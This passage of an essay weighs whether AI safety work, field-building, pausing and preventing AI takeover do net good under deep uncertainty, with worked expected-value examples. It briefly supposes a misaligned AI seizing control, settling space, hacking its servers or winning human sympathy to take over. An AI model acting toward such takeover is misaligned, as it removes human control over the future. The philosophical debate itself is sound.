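Suppose that if any one of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, powerful AI would arrive only two months later, because the other two would have filled the gap. If none of them had existed, it might arrive four years later. Each company could then truthfully say that it made a difference of two months, but someone who believes that the safety movement led to all three has to count the four years. The earlier estimates of ChatGPT's effect, which range from one to 16 weeks, don't measure this difference because they are based on a world where the companies already exist.

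henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, compares the people who warned about AI to the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept his findings from other scientists, and he pressed the American government to build a bomb only once it seemed that Germany was building one. henryaj doubts that the AI companies had a comparable rival when they began. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says the race was inevitable, although Google and others had their own reasons to invest in AI.

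Bergal replies that a world without the movement would probably be worse off. AI might have arrived somewhat later, but people would have faced the risks with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully. For example, suppose that without the movement, powerful AI would be ten years away and an average of 200 people would work on safety during that time, for a total of 2,000 years of work. With the movement, AI is only seven years away, but 1,000 people work on safety, for a total of 7,000 years of work. In this case, the movement brings AI three years closer but more than triples the amount of safety work done before it arrives.

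The result depends on how useful each year of work is. Competition between companies might leave so little time to apply the findings that each year is worth only a quarter as much. The 7,000 years would then count as 1,750, and the movement would have done more harm than good. Critics can therefore accept Bergal's point about preparation and still disagree about the net effect.

The benefits of field-building go beyond research. 80,000 Hours gives it some of the credit for export controls, international meetings and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Best practices already exist*, the founder of the training program ML4Good writes that by mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023. 80,000 Hours also notes that surveys tend to find the public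 more concerned than excited about AI, though they seldom ask about catastrophic risk.

Some of this would also have happened anyway. ChatGPT alarmed many people who had never heard of the safety movement, and governments might have set up institutes in response. Someone who argues that the companies would have been founded without the movement, but the institutes would not, needs evidence for both claims. So does a critic who blames the movement for the companies but says public concern would have arisen without it.

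### Some good, some bad

People who know the field well disagree about the net effect of field-building. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, believes past field-building has probably left us in a much better position. One commenter on Bergal's essay thinks its effect so far has probably been strongly negative if we count the founding of the three companies, but isn't sure we should. Habryka replies that anyone who counts costs that broadly must also count benefits broadly. One benefit is that people now turn for advice to a community with a long public record of taking the problem seriously. He finds it plausible, but not obvious, that the net effect is negative.

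Many of these sources have something at stake. Bergal funds field-building, 80,000 Hours does it, and the founder of ML4Good tells readers to discount his account because of his role. *What just happened?* criticizes a way of working that its author regrets having followed, which could bias the author's judgment in the other direction.

None of them claims that the good and bad effects are equal. Habryka is very uncertain about the total effect, and a small extra benefit would not resolve that uncertainty. He is more confident about broad kinds of field-building. He predicts that some kinds will be extremely good and others extremely bad, though he allows that many individual organizations may have the opposite effect from the rest of their kind. His rough test is whether a program sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, or puts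 them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

If he is right, the total matters much less than it seems. Suppose there are 100 programs, and half do 10 units of good each while the other half do 10 units of harm. The total is exactly zero. A funder who can tell the two kinds apart 70 percent of the time will approve 35 good programs and 15 bad ones, for a total of

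(35 × 10) − (15 × 10) = +200.

Even if the considerations did cancel out across the whole field, that would therefore be a poor reason to ignore a particular grant. Bergal likewise advises people who are skeptical of field-building in general to look for specific projects they would support. Past harms are also an unreliable guide to future ones. Companies and investors now put huge sums into AI for their own reasons, so another warning is much less likely to create a major competitor than it was in 2015. But field-builders can still do harm by misrepresenting the risks, putting off talented people or political allies, or giving influence to someone who abuses it (Bergal's example is Sam Bankman-Fried).

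### More influence for people with your values

*Capacity-building* is a broader strategy that includes field-building. Its supporters reason that people in the future will know more than we do, so if we can't tell which acts are good in the long run, we can at least give more money, skill and influence to future people who share our values, and let them decide. DiGiovanni doubts that this is robustly good. He distinguishes high-footprint capacity-building, such as starting movements or gaining influence over AI companies, from low-footprint capacity-building, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively.

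The history of OpenAI partly supports his doubts about the high-footprint kind. People who cared about safety gained a lot of influence there, but influence can change the people who have it. *What just happened?* admits that its author joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, and once voted down a forum post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. Suppose that a recruit who keeps their original priorities does 1 unit of good, while one who adopts the company's priorities does 3 units of harm. Recruiting then does good overall only if more than three-quarters of recruits keep their priorities.

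DiGiovanni's own objection would apply even if nobody's priorities changed. "Influence" covers many things, including access to advanced AI, sway over governments, bargaining power and protection from catastrophe. More of one can mean less of another. For example, helping the United States win the AI race might give liberal democratic values more influence, but it might raise the risk that nobody can control the AI. We would have to compare these effects to know whether our values had gained influence overall.

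Low-footprint capacity-building avoids most of these problems, but DiGiovanni thinks it has its own. If you save money for later, others may follow your example and fail to fund an urgent, highly valuable project. If you spend your free time studying one strategy, you may come to overestimate its importance and do something worse than you otherwise would have. He grants that these worries may look like nitpicking.

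The first worry is weak for someone who saves privately, since nobody can imitate savings they don't know about. It also assumes that the urgent project was good, but on DiGiovanni's view we usually can't tell. The second worry is harder to avoid, because people can't study anything without changing what they pay attention to. But it would count equally against studying the question less, since whatever you studied instead would also affect your judgment. A more practical problem is that money saved for wiser successors is useless if a catastrophe happens before they can spend it.

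### Can rough models guide a movement?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked DiGiovanni whether we would still be clueless about how to found AI safety movements if we had a theory of society and politics about as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni said we would, because founding a movement that makes the far future go better is too different from the cases such a theory would cover.

Another participant then asked DiGiovanni to imagine an equally good theory of the right cases, which are movements that try to shape transformative technologies. If that theory would help, research could remedy our ignorance. If it wouldn't, DiGiovanni needs to explain why. Perhaps nobody could ever check the theory against the far future, or perhaps nobody has thought of the most important effects.

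The same participant disputed DiGiovanni's claim that early warnings about AI had seemed robustly good. They remembered someone saying at a 2015 conference that an early AI safety organization was doing more harm than good because of attention hazards. They thought people had misjudged a risk they knew about. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about the risk only in general terms, without seeing the particular ways it could happen. The difference matters because people can correct a bad estimate by studying the risk, which they can't do if nobody has thought of it.

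Ngo's broader objection is that ordinary decisions have the same problem. Someone choosing a job can't list every possible consequence, has only a vague idea of what each job would be like, and will certainly overlook something important. Yet we don't usually conclude that they have no reason to prefer one job to another. If rough models are good enough for choosing a job, Ngo sees no clear reason why they should fail when we try to improve the world as a whole.

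DiGiovanni answers that a rough model is good enough only if the comparison doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about the missing details. People understand fairly well how jobs affect their lives and can learn from many others who have made similar choices, but they have no such experience with the far future. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't put all of field-building in the same category.

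A funder can find out within a few years whether a fellowship's graduates work on safety, and can improve the program if they don't. Interviews and old letters can show whether warnings about AI influenced the people who founded AI companies. It is harder to estimate how much later powerful AI would have come without those warnings, but the progress of developers with no ties to the safety movement is some evidence. No record can yet show whether the time lost was worth more than the preparation gained, because the dangers the movement warned about are still ahead.

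## Preventing AI takeover when the value of the future is uncertain

Most of the cases so far were about whether a job, a pause or a grant would help prevent an AI catastrophe, on the assumption that preventing one is good. Prevention is clearly good for people alive today. But the future could contain vast suffering as well as vast happiness, so someone who also counts everyone who might live over the next billions of years may not know whether prevention is good or bad overall.

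### Is survival good in expectation?

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) grants that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it, but still concludes that lowering the risk of extinction is good in expectation.

A common argument for this conclusion is that powerful people are likely to use their resources more often to make lives good than to make them bad, because many people want others to be happy and very few want others to suffer for its own sake. But people can also cause suffering as a by-product. Hardly anyone who buys cheap meat wants animals to suffer, yet factory farms make them suffer on an enormous scale. A civilization that spreads through space might be just as indifferent to digital minds, meaning computer systems that can feel.

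Another argument is that survival lets wiser people decide later whether to settle other planets, whereas extinction is irreversible. But this option adds value only if people who are willing to call off settlement discover that they should. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that careful people will be in charge and the future will be worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that careless people will be in charge and it will be worth −30. The expected value is 7 − 9 = −2. The option to call off settlement doesn't raise this figure, because the careful people would have no reason to use it and the careless people would not be willing to.

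The answer also depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. A future with 1,000 units of happiness and 50 units of suffering is worth +950 if a unit of each counts equally. If a unit of suffering counts 30 times as much, the same future is worth −500. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argue, in reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that reducing extinction risk could have negative expected value. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute, a research group, argued more cautiously in 2022 that we should not assume humanity's expansion would be highly positive.

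In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future would be worth 30 on a scale where the best achievable future is worth 100. The expected value is 0.8 × 30 = 24. Making survival certain raises it to 30, while making the future as good as possible raises it to 80, so improving the future offers far more than securing it in this example. If the future had negative value, making survival more likely would lower the expected value.

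The value of humanity's survival also depends on other civilizations, which might settle the space that humanity would leave empty. Suppose humanity would settle all of this space and create a future worth 0.3 per unit of space, while in humanity's absence other civilizations would settle 60 percent of it and create a future worth 0.8 per unit. Humanity's survival then changes the total value by 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.8) = −0.18. If the other civilizations' future would be worth −0.5 per unit instead, the change is 0.3 − (0.6 × −0.5) = +0.6. Nobody has any evidence about which value is closer to the truth.

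An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave outer space to whoever comes next, but an AI that seized control might settle outer space itself. To know whether preventing a takeover is good in the long run, we therefore have to compare a future that people shape with one that an AI shapes.

### Safer AI and vast suffering

MichaelStJules (2021) posed a version of this problem on an effective altruism forum in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. *S-risks* are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that killed everyone while pursuing some goal unrelated to minds might never create another being that could suffer. Safety work makes that outcome less likely, but by keeping people alive or giving AI goals that involve conscious beings, it also allows futures with enormous numbers of such beings, some of them in misery.

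A participant called steve2152, who disclosed a conflict of interest, answered by comparing AI development to a game of darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, a very good outcome. The rest of the board represents AIs with distorted versions of human goals, some of which would cause terrible suffering. A dart that misses the board is an AI with no interest in minds, and it scores zero.

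Let the bullseye score 100 and the rest of the board −50. Whether better aim helps depends on where the darts would land without it:

| | Off the board | On the board, off center | Bullseye | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor aim, mostly misses the board | 90% | 9% | 1% | −3.5 |
| The same thrower after some practice | 50% | 40% | 10% | −10 |
| Fair aim, always hits the board | 0% | 90% | 10% | −35 |
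| The same thrower after some practice | 0% | 60% | 40% | +10 |

Safety work could increase s-risks if developers would otherwise build AIs with goals far from the ones they intend, but reduce them if the goals would already be fairly close. steve2152 thought they would be fairly close by default, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend. He therefore expected safety work to reduce s-risks on balance, though he did not claim his argument was watertight and allowed that researchers who expect a different kind of AI might disagree. MichaelStJules doubted both that developers would come close by default and that safety work would reduce s-risks if they did. Even then, an AI whose goals are closer to ours might create more conscious beings, and might get into conflicts with other powerful agents who threaten those beings.

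They also discussed the danger that a programmer's sign error could make an AI maximize suffering instead of minimizing it. steve2152 thought it was clearly better for someone to study such errors in advance than for nobody to. He imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game, where one team studies the rulebook and the other watches television. The first team may come up with bad strategies, but he would still bet on it.

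MichaelStJules agreed that private study is mostly harmless but worried that publishing it could draw attention away from other problems. The two moved closer to agreement, and both could accept that some safety research is good on some plausible views and harmless on the others, while other research is good on some views and harmful on others. They disagreed about how much research falls into each group.

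MichaelStJules also quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, who found that nearly every AI project he investigated was almost as likely to do harm as good. steve2152 suspected that this was truer of policy projects than of technical ones. Such projects can still have expected values far from zero. For example, a project with a 48 percent chance of doing 5 units of harm and a 52 percent chance of doing 10 units of good has an expected value of 5.2 − 2.4 = +2.8 units.

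### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni once criticized Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion and recommended other ways of improving the long-run future, such as reducing s-risks. His later argument also counts against those alternatives. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that if we give equal weight to everyone, however distant, we have no good grounds to think that any act has better total consequences than any other.

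*Unawareness* means having thought of some possible outcomes only in coarse outline, or not at all. "A misaligned AI takes over" is coarse because it covers worlds in which the AI fills space with flourishing minds, worlds in which it fills space with machinery, and many others. DiGiovanni calls the set of possibilities that no one has thought of the "catch-all".

In June 2026 he restated the argument with three premises:

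1. **Normative.** To prefer one act for its total consequences, we need to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences of both acts, would assign it a higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act fits a sensible rule of thumb.
2. **Conceptual.** If our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that idealized self to favor either act. In that case we should neither assign precise expected values nor go with a best guess.
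3. **Empirical.** Our picture is that coarse for any pair of acts.

It follows that, from this impartial standpoint, no act is better than any other, or than doing nothing. But DiGiovanni thinks honesty, compassion and care for the people we love can still guide us.

The normative premise is less demanding than it looks, because it concerns what we should expect the idealized self to say, not what we know it would say. Someone with equally strong reasons to think it would say +5 and −5 should expect zero.

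The critic who devised the example of Alice's hidden piles objects to the conceptual premise on the grounds that people can have good reasons they can't spell out. Mathematicians, for instance, often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. DiGiovanni agrees that a reason doesn't need a formal statement, but he denies that our intuitions about the far future deserve the same trust, because we can't check them against how the next billion years turn out the way mathematicians can eventually check theirs against proofs.

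The critic's objection to the empirical premise is harder to answer. We feel sure that eating a sandwich won't kill us, even though we haven't thought of everything that could go wrong. DiGiovanni replies, much as he did about choosing a job, that we know how food works and have a long record of eating it safely. But the critic points out that whatever we are unaware of lies outside our knowledge of how things work, so we can't measure whether there is less of it for sandwiches than for AI policy. The safety record still matters, because it is evidence that surprises about sandwiches are rare, whatever their source, and we have no such record for attempts to improve the far future.

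Dividing the future into narrower categories would not eliminate the coarseness, because every category would still contain worlds of very different value. There would also be too many categories for anyone to assign a careful probability to each. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether several AI systems share power, yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 categories, and twenty yield more than a million.

### Four possible futures

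DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with a research program meant to prevent AI takeover. He assumes that the future will soon settle permanently into one of four outcomes, and that the program affects which outcome occurs but not how good each one is. A change of 0.01 in the table is one percentage point.

| Long-run outcome | Change in probability due to the program | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
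| A rogue AI settles space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The program could make an AI takeover more likely by speeding up AI or making companies complacent. "Anything else" includes a war that keeps everyone on Earth from reaching space, perhaps leaving space to another civilization. DiGiovanni calls the figures wild guesses.

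Suppose the program lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 2 percentage points. One point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to anything else. If a rogue AI future is worth 0.7, a benevolent human one 2.0, a malevolent one −0.2 and anything else 0, the program changes the expected value of the future by

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

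Now change only the value of the benevolent human future, from 2.0 to 0.2:

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 0.2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = −0.0122.

The program succeeds equally well in both cases, but in the second it makes the future worse. The break-even value of a benevolent human future is 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI future, because only half of the probability that the program removes from the rogue AI future shifts to the benevolent human one.

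DiGiovanni suggests that people with good intentions could still create a future worth less than a third of one created by an AI that seized power, because humans might reflect less than AI systems before fixing their values for good, or cooperate less with others. A reader who finds this incredible could insist that the human future is worth at least as much as the AI's. But if both are worth 0.7, the program's effect is still −0.0072. By contrast, someone who thinks a rogue AI's future would be worth nothing gets +0.0198 in the first case and +0.0018 in the second. The sign of the effect in this example therefore depends mostly on how much good we think a world without human control could contain.

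In another of DiGiovanni's examples, the values stay fixed and the program's effectiveness varies. A rogue AI future is worth 0, a benevolent one 0.6, a malevolent one −0.1 and anything else 0.5. In both cases considered, the program makes a benevolent future 1 percentage point more likely and a malevolent one 0.5 points more likely. If it also makes a rogue AI future 0.5 points less likely and anything else 1 point less likely, expected value changes by +0.0005. If it backfires, making a rogue AI future 0.5 points more likely and anything else 2 points less likely, the change is −0.0045.

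Even agreement on the order of the outcomes may not be enough. Say that a program moves 10 percentage points from the rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from the rogue AI to malevolent humans. If the three futures are worth 0.6, 0.65 and −0.4, the effect is

0.10 × (0.65 − 0.6) + 0.01 × (−0.4 − 0.6) = 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005.

The program is ten times as likely to produce the best outcome as the worst, but the worst is much further from the middle outcome than the best is.

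These sums prove only that the sign can change within DiGiovanni's ranges. He has to argue separately that a reasonable person must use ranges that wide, and other philosophers reject that claim.

### Could AI safety be nearly worthless?

Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accept that credences about the far future may be imprecise, but they deny that any reasonable set of credences includes one on which spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation.

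That is one life per $100,000. At the $3,000 per life that Greaves uses for bednets, $100 saves about 0.033 lives, or 33 times as many. To save one life per $100,000, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to save 10,000 lives in expectation. With 8 billion people alive, that means lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 800,000. Anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and that research can reduce it at all will find it hard to believe that $1 billion would achieve less.

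But a program can also fall short by doing harm. If the same $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.10 percentage points through research and raises it by 0.11 points by speeding up AI, it causes a net 800,000 deaths in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate such possibilities. They disagree about whether a reasonable person could think the harm is larger than the benefit, which depends on evidence such as estimates of capability spillover. That evidence may settle the matter for someone who counts only people now alive, but someone who counts the far future must also defend a view about the value of the four outcomes, which studies of spillover don't address.

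### Do unknown unknowns cancel?

The four-outcome model leaves out effects that nobody has thought of. People often set these aside, arguing that they cancel in expectation.

MacAskill says this about an act's influence on which people are born over the coming millennia. The symmetry there supports his claim, since any story in which the act leads to a tyrant has an exact counterpart in which refraining does. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, extends the idea to kinds of events we can't yet imagine. If we have no idea what they will be like and no reason to think they favor one outcome, he would keep the same estimate but be less sure of it.

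Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), in *AMA*, published a discussion in which a participant put the case more sharply. An urn holds coins with one black side and one gray side. For every coin that leans towards gray, it holds one that leans equally far towards black. You draw a coin without knowing its bias. The philosopher James Joyce holds that your credence in gray should be exactly one half, because the possibilities are symmetrical. Why not treat unimagined effects in the same way? (The participant posted the question on behalf of the AI model Claude.)

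DiGiovanni accepts a probability of one half for the coin. He thinks unimagined effects are different because we know something about how people come to think of new considerations. His main argument is that discovering one effect can change what we should expect from the rest. Suppose the unknown effects of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds sum to zero, and you then learn that the campaign might help a misaligned AI win human sympathy and take over. This is a new reason against the campaign, and it may also be evidence about the effects you haven't discovered. Those still sum to zero only if the evidence that they are worse than you thought exactly balances the evidence that they are better.

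Working out which way to revise the estimate is surprisingly hard. If you knew that five of ten considerations were good and five were bad, finding a bad one would leave five good ones among the remaining nine, so you should become more optimistic about the rest. If you instead thought every possible share of bad considerations was equally likely, finding a bad one would raise the chance that the next is bad from 1/2 to 2/3. And if people had searched only for objections, finding one would tell you almost nothing about the share that is bad.

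One objection is that these revisions may still average to zero. Suppose the known effects of the campaign are worth +6 and you value the unknown ones at 0. The next effect you discover is equally likely to be worth +4 or −4, and it will move your estimate of the remaining unknown effects by 1 in the same direction. Your total will then be either 11 or 1, which average to 6, your original estimate. If you could predict that the average would be lower, you should have lowered your estimate already.

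This is a good reply to the claim that a discovery breaks the symmetry. A future discovery will break it, but that doesn't show that it is broken now. But people have already made many discoveries. Someone who has concluded from them that the unknown effects are worth −5 has a total of 1 and expects it to become 6 or −4, which also satisfies the rule that revisions must average to zero. That rule limits how we expect our present estimate to change, but it doesn't determine what the estimate should be.

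Past discoveries might indicate whether undiscovered considerations are more likely to be positive or negative. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist named Andrew who has found five important considerations, worth 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. Their average is 1, with a standard error of 2.6, so Andrew has very weak evidence that the next one will be positive. Estimating its value at 1 is better than assuming zero, because the estimate uses what Andrew has learned, but it works only if the five are a representative sample of all considerations.

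DiGiovanni doubts that the considerations we have thought of are a representative sample, because people notice considerations that interest them, hear others from friends, and inherit many from the founders of their movement. He doesn't claim that this makes us too optimistic or too pessimistic. He rightly objects that the reply that these biases presumably cancel out too just repeats the original assumption.

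A commenter saw DiGiovanni's argument as good news, reasoning that if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions at once, and that not knowing how to revise an estimate is different from having no reason to revise it.

However, a bias of unknown direction can be small. If the known effects are worth +6 and the unknown ones between −3 and +3, the campaign does good under every credence in the set, but if the unknown effects are worth between −10 and +10, we can't tell whether it does more good than harm. In the *AMA* discussion, the participant who raised the urn example also asked whether the biases justify only a limited spread. DiGiovanni's conclusion requires a wide spread, and his main evidence for one is how often people have had to change their minds.

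### How often a new consideration reverses the verdict

Bostrom calls a consideration *crucial* if accounting for it would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. DiGiovanni collects examples. Campaigns against eating beef seemed good for animals until people realized that diners might switch to chicken, which requires raising and killing many more animals for the same amount of meat. Faster technological progress seemed good until people worried that it would leave less time to make AI safe.

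Greaves and MacAskill give a more dramatic example. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. We may be in a similar position.

Tomasik's example of an altruist in 1800 suggests that people can improve a future they cannot foresee. The altruist could not have predicted computers or nuclear weapons, but could have guessed, largely correctly, that peace, wisdom and fair institutions would help. DiGiovanni replies that human welfare over those two centuries depended on fairly familiar social forces, which may not govern a future of superintelligent machines. He adds that the record of those centuries looks worse once we count farmed animals.

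A participant in the *AMA* discussion asked for the clearest case in which someone was confident that an act was good and later became equally confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested the beef example. The participant remembered reading about that problem in a 2007 essay, and thought that people had misjudged a known risk, as they had with the early warnings about AI. The participant also found that effective altruists in 2026 mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. If so, most of the large surprises may already have been discovered, though the participant allowed that people might have been bad at looking for them.

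Someone else thought that a few decades were too short a test. Chinese alchemists looking for eternal life discovered gunpowder, and they could not have foreseen modern war, however careful they were. The example shows how much an act's effects can differ from its purpose, but others would probably have discovered gunpowder eventually, so it is hard to say how much difference the alchemists made.

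In August 2026 the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* published entries from a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. The competition drew 76 essays. The three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, reported that none had significantly changed their minds. One entrant tried to calculate how likely a reversal is. Let v be your present estimate of how much better one act is than another, and let s be the typical distance by which you expect further thought to move that estimate. If you can't predict the direction of your own revisions, then

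chance of a reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + (v / s)²).

If v is 6, the chance is at most 1/10 when s is 2, 1/2 when s is 6, and 4/5 when s is 12.

The entrant compares this to computer chess. A program searches longer when its choice of best move has recently changed, and stops when the choice has been stable for a while. Similarly, people could keep looking for considerations until new ones rarely change their verdict. The entrant thinks this will happen fairly soon, because people tend to start with whatever seems most important to them.

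The formula needs a precise v, which DiGiovanni denies that we have. The entrant also admits that the formula covers only reversals that come from thinking harder about what we already know. It doesn't protect against new facts or a mistaken view of what is important. The value of s also has to come from the record of past discoveries. A chess program's record is reliable because the program keeps searching until it chooses a move, but people's verdicts also become stable when they stop looking for crucial considerations.

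## What separates a justified cancellation from an evasion

People who say that opposing considerations cancel may have found a real balance or stopped weighing too early. The differences among the seven cases help show which has happened.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Source of symmetry | Stakes | Evidence | Can people undo it? | Does a more exact option settle the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
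| Helping a stranger, giving bednets | Exact for chance meetings and births, none for population effects | A safe crossing or a life, plus vast unknown effects | Good on the direct benefit, mixed on population | No | Partly |
| Pascal's wager and mugging | An imagined rival, with no reason for an exact match | As large as the mugger likes, or infinite | Almost none | A lost wallet matters little, a lost reward may be final | No |
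| Safety research | None | Days or weeks of AI progress | Histories of earlier methods, possible experiments | Staff can change projects but can't retract methods | Often, project by project |
| Pausing AI | None | Human survival, and deaths during the delay | Some, on the pace of AI and rivals' leads | Mostly, though a lost lead may stay lost | Often, once we know who stops and when |
| Publishing research and models | None | From one weak cipher to catastrophic misuse | Tests before release | Withholding usually, releasing never | Usually, once we know what goes to whom |
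| Building the field | None | Possibly years of AI progress | Good on careers, poor on what would have happened anyway | Programs can close, but companies they inspire remain | Often, program by program |
| Preventing takeover | None for known futures, disputed for unimagined effects | Everyone who might ever live | Almost none about the far future | No | Not for the far future |

Only the first row has an exact symmetry, and only for effects that nobody can trace. In the five choices about AI, anyone who says that the known effects cancel has to rely on estimates, and those estimates must match more closely as the stakes grow.

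Options that people can gather evidence about tend to be ones they can also define more exactly. In the four cases about research, pausing, publishing and field-building, people can learn something about the main effects and can restate the option more exactly until it is clearer whether its net effect is good or bad. They can do neither with the mugger's offer or the far future.

### Six tests

One test is whether every story has a precise counterpart in which the act and its alternative are swapped. Greaves relies on such counterparts for the way that helping a stranger changes who is later born, and they do exist there. The worry that publishing a model's weights lets a careless rival catch up has no precise counterpart. The swapped story would be that the rival catches up because the developer kept the weights secret. Secrecy might conceivably spur the rival to work harder, but that is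 a different story with its own probability. Yim would expect some effects of helping a stranger to fail the test too, so it makes sense to apply it to each effect rather than to the whole act.

Opposing effects cancel out only if they are about the same size. Jane's job on DeepMind's safety team both helped safety and sped up AI. But on the invented figures, she added more than a day of safety work and brought powerful AI about 18 minutes closer, so the two effects didn't cancel.

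*Does a small sweetener break the tie?* Preventing an AI takeover could save the eight billion people alive today, far fewer than might live over the next billions of years. If the far-future effects of prevention summed to zero, saving those eight billion would be reason enough to favor prevention. DiGiovanni counts everyone equally but remains undecided, so he can't be treating the far-future effects as a tie. Someone who favors prevention because of those eight billion lives alone has assumed a tie and needs a reason for it, such as a precise counterpart or a pair of matching estimates.

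One test of a cancellation is whether anyone has listed and estimated the main considerations. Shulman complained that people often mention thousands of considerations without producing any. In the dispute about field-building, people mostly give overall verdicts and few figures. A participant in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* guesses that most people who raised early alarms about AI had ranges for the net effect that "comfortably straddled zero". But a range that includes zero is not an estimate of zero. The range from −40 to +60, for example, has a midpoint of +10. The list doesn't have to be complete, as long as whatever is missing is too small to change the sign of the net effect.

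One test of a cancellation is whether it still holds when the option is described more exactly. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that it could matter enormously whether people have two months or six to align AI at the stage when it can automate its own development and might hack the servers it runs on. A pause that adds four months at that stage would triple the time available, while adding four months to ten years of ordinary development would extend it by only about 3 percent. Someone who can't say whether "a pause" would help may be able to once they know which kind a speaker means.

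One test is whether someone applies the same standard to the option they favor. DiGiovanni clearly passes, because his argument about preventing takeover also counts against reducing s-risks, which he had earlier recommended. A funder fails if they want proof that another group's research won't speed up AI but presume that the spillover from their own grants balances out.

### Is the present pace of AI the best one?

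An inconclusive argument usually leaves things as they are, and people tend to favor whatever is already the case. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) review the psychological evidence for this bias. In one study, Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with cheaper, less reliable service, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Sixty percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second preferred to keep the service they had, and fewer than 6 percent of each group chose the other group's. Bostrom and Ord admit that it is hard to prove anyone irrational, but they find the many studies of this kind suggestive.

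Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* applies to people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too, they are claiming that the quantity is at a *local optimum*, a value better than those just above and below it. Few values are, so they owe an explanation. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people would not want anyone to raise or lower.

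Someone who thinks that either slowing AI down or speeding it up would do more harm than good must believe that the present pace is about the best one. Suppose, for illustration, that the best pace is equally likely to lie anywhere from half to twice the present one. The chance that it lies within one percent of the present pace is then 2 / 150, or about 1.3 percent. The pace also keeps changing, so a person who defended an earlier, slower pace and now defends this one has to explain why the best pace has risen as well.

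Someone who says that the arguments for a slightly slower and a slightly faster pace cancel exactly faces the same difficulty. If a small change in either direction makes no difference, the curve that relates the pace of AI to expected value must be level at the present pace. A curve is level at a peak, a trough or a flat stretch. The test doesn't count against someone who can't tell which way the curve slopes, because that person hasn't claimed that it is level.

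Defenders of the status quo can sometimes meet the challenge. They can argue that some process has already tuned the current value, as evolution may have tuned the size of the human heart to the size of the body. That argument doesn't work for the pace of AI, which companies set by competing with one another. A better reply is that the transition itself has drawbacks. Bostrom and Ord point out that the United States might lose by switching to the metric system, even though the metric system is superior. Similarly, a treaty that slowed AI by 1 percent might not be worth the trouble of negotiating. A defender can also appeal to risk, but only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

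The test is weaker for large changes, because the range between them is wider and so more likely to contain an optimum. For example, someone can reasonably oppose both a permanent ban on AI and a tenfold increase in spending.

Bostrom and Ord devised a *double reversal test* to deal with the costs of change. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent treatment can make up for the loss. Surely people should take the treatment. Years later the poison clears, and intelligence begins to rise above its original level. It would be absurd to put the poison back, which suggests that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

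Suppose a surge of investment would speed up AI development by a tenth, and governments adopt safety rules that slow it by the same amount. When the surge ends, development will be about a tenth slower than it was at first. Anyone who would keep the rules then has a strong reason to favor them today. Someone who would repeal them is at least consistent in preferring the current pace. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar preference for the current average height, since clothes and buildings fit people as they are, but preferring the status quo still needs a reason of that kind.

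### When every argument supports the same choice

People can protect a favored project in the same way as the status quo. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is best for that too.

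Suppose we rank 100 causes by how much they help the arts, and again by how much they improve welfare. If the two rankings are unrelated, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the same cause comes first in both. The rankings are usually somewhat related, which raises the chance, but different causes still tend to come first. For example, a fast serve helps a tennis player, but the fastest servers are not the best players. The same cause coming first in both rankings is unsurprising only if there are few causes or the rankings are very closely related.

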